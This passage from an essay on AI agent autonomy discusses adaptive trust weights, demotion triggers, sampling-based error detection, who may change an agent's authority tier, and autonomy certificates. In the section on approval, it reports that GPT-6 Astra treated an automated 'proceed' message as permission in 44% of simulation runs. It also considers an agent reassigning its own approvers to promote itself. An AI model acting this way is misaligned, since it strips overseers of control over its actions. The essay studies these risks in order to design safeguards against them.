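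Instead of a sudden handover, Tan proposes a fallback that works without a person. If the agent can't complete an update safely, it could leave the old version running and isolate the computer until someone is available. This gives the administrator time to understand the problem, although isolating a computer in a hospital may cause problems of its own.

### Giving advice a variable weight

Stages create sharp boundaries, since an agent may need approval on Monday and none on Tuesday. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, replaces them with a weight α between 0 and 1:

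final recommendation = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The reference score comes from a process the organisation has validated independently. If the agent scores the Tarnpack flaw at 8.8, the reference score is 6.8 and the agent's weight, α, is 0.25, the final score is 7.3. The organisation raises or lowers α as it learns how reliable the agent is. The AI's stated confidence is one input, but Dixon doesn't consider it sufficient reason for trust.

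The model sets α by weighing the expected benefit of the AI's advice against several penalties. One penalty grows with α and with what Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk, which combines how uncertain the organisation is, how abruptly its beliefs have changed and how serious the consequences could be. Another grows with the square of the distance from the reference.

In a simplified version, the benefit is αG, the uncertainty penalty is αB and the penalty for departing from the reference is α²D. The best weight α is (G − B) / (2D), as long as the result is between 0 and 1. With G at 10, B at 4 and D at 6, α is 0.5. If rising uncertainty doubles B to 8, α falls to about 0.17, and once B reaches 10, α is zero and the organisation ignores the AI. The agent's authority therefore falls automatically as conditions become less certain, even if it hasn't made an error.

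Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones in simulations. Dixon's policy scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but a simpler rule did better when the AI was persistently poor. The comparison somewhat favours Dixon's policy because it measures success by the objective that policy is designed to maximise.

The method suits amounts and scores better than choices between two actions, since a firm either publishes a vulnerability or doesn't. It also needs a reference for each case. If an engineer takes 30 minutes to produce one, the organisation saves nothing by giving the AI a high weight. Using a variable weight would take much less work where an older automatic system can supply the reference.

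### When to take authority back

Promotion should take a long time because evidence accumulates slowly, but demotion should be possible within minutes. Some events justify it immediately:

- The agent acts outside its scope, even if nobody suffers harm.
- The supplier changes the model, or the company changes its instructions or tools.
- A backup or another way of undoing its actions stops working.
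- The agent starts to receive a new kind of case, or someone is deliberately trying to mislead it.
- Monitoring fails, so the company can no longer see what the agent is doing.

The company needs a threshold for ordinary errors. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 decisions a week and people check 50 at random. If the error rate rises to 5%, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one error that week. If it rises only to 1%, the chance is 39%. Random checks usually detect a large increase in errors within a week but may take several weeks to detect a small one.

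A very strict threshold can also demote an acceptable agent. If the company accepts an error rate of 0.1% and demotes the agent after any single error in the sample, this will happen in about 5% of weeks, or two to three times a year. Requiring two errors within four weeks would cause fewer false alarms but delay the response to real problems. The company could reasonably use the stricter rule for serious errors and the looser one for minor ones.

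Demoting an agent to advisory status works only if people can take over its decisions. A company that dismisses its reviewers after promoting an agent has nobody to send the cases to, and people who haven't assessed a patch for a year may do it badly. The random checks help by keeping some reviewers in practice. The organisations Yalon describes as too immature to expand their staff would also struggle to resume the work. A company should include the cost of maintaining a fallback when it estimates the savings from removing review.

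### Who may change the tier

Tan distinguishes carrying out a decision from having the authority to change how it is made, which he calls revision authority. The hospital's agent may decide to install an update on Tuesday without authority to change the rule that allows this. If it could also change that rule, the hospital's other limits would last only until the agent changed them.

Tan would leave a system's purpose and its standard of correctness to people, but his definition of an "AI-native" system lets an AI reassign who or what makes each decision below that level. This may be sensible for choosing which data a computer keeps in fast memory, where software can measure the result and restore the old method. But if an agent could also reassign who approves its actions, it could move itself from advisory to decisional status.

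A safer rule lets an agent, its monitor or any member of staff lower the agent's authority, but allows only named people to raise it. The team that runs the agent can propose a promotion and supply the evidence, but someone else should approve it, preferably someone who is responsible for any losses and doesn't gain from faster decisions. This resembles Fama and Jensen's separation of those who propose a plan from those who ratify it.

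The approval must also be unmistakable. In the ten scenarios from AISI's simulation that provoked the most attacks, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. Each time, it received an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. It treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. Asking for permission offers little protection if the agent decides for itself what counts as approval. A change of tier should therefore be a setting in the software that controls the agent's tools, where a message to the agent has no effect.

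### Autonomy certificates

Outside bodies could also limit promotion. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role and proposes autonomy certificates, which state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. The developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent stays at or below a certain level. A government agency, non-profit or company then runs private tests and either issues the certificate or asks for changes.

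The certificate becomes invalid if the agent or its environment changes. A hospital that gives its update agent access to a database would need a new certificate, though small changes could go through a faster process. Requiring recertification deals with outdated records, but suppliers may release models faster than anyone can certify them.

Feng and colleagues suggest using an assisted evaluation to find an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't reach a chosen success rate, a user helps it a little more in each round, starting with approvals and rejections, until it reaches that rate. The least help it needs determines its level, so an agent that needs none is at level 5.

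This evaluation measures how much help the agent needs, not how much authority it should have. It also seems inconsistent with Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, because a more capable agent would automatically receive a higher level. The classification also depends on the required success rate. At 95%, an agent that is wrong in one case out of 20 could be classed as fully autonomous.

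A certificate would be more useful if it also listed the class of decisions, the highest error rate consistent with the tests, the number of scope violations and the date of the model. The hospital could then use the certified error rate and its own losses in its break-even calculation. The certificate would set an upper limit, but the hospital could choose a lower one.
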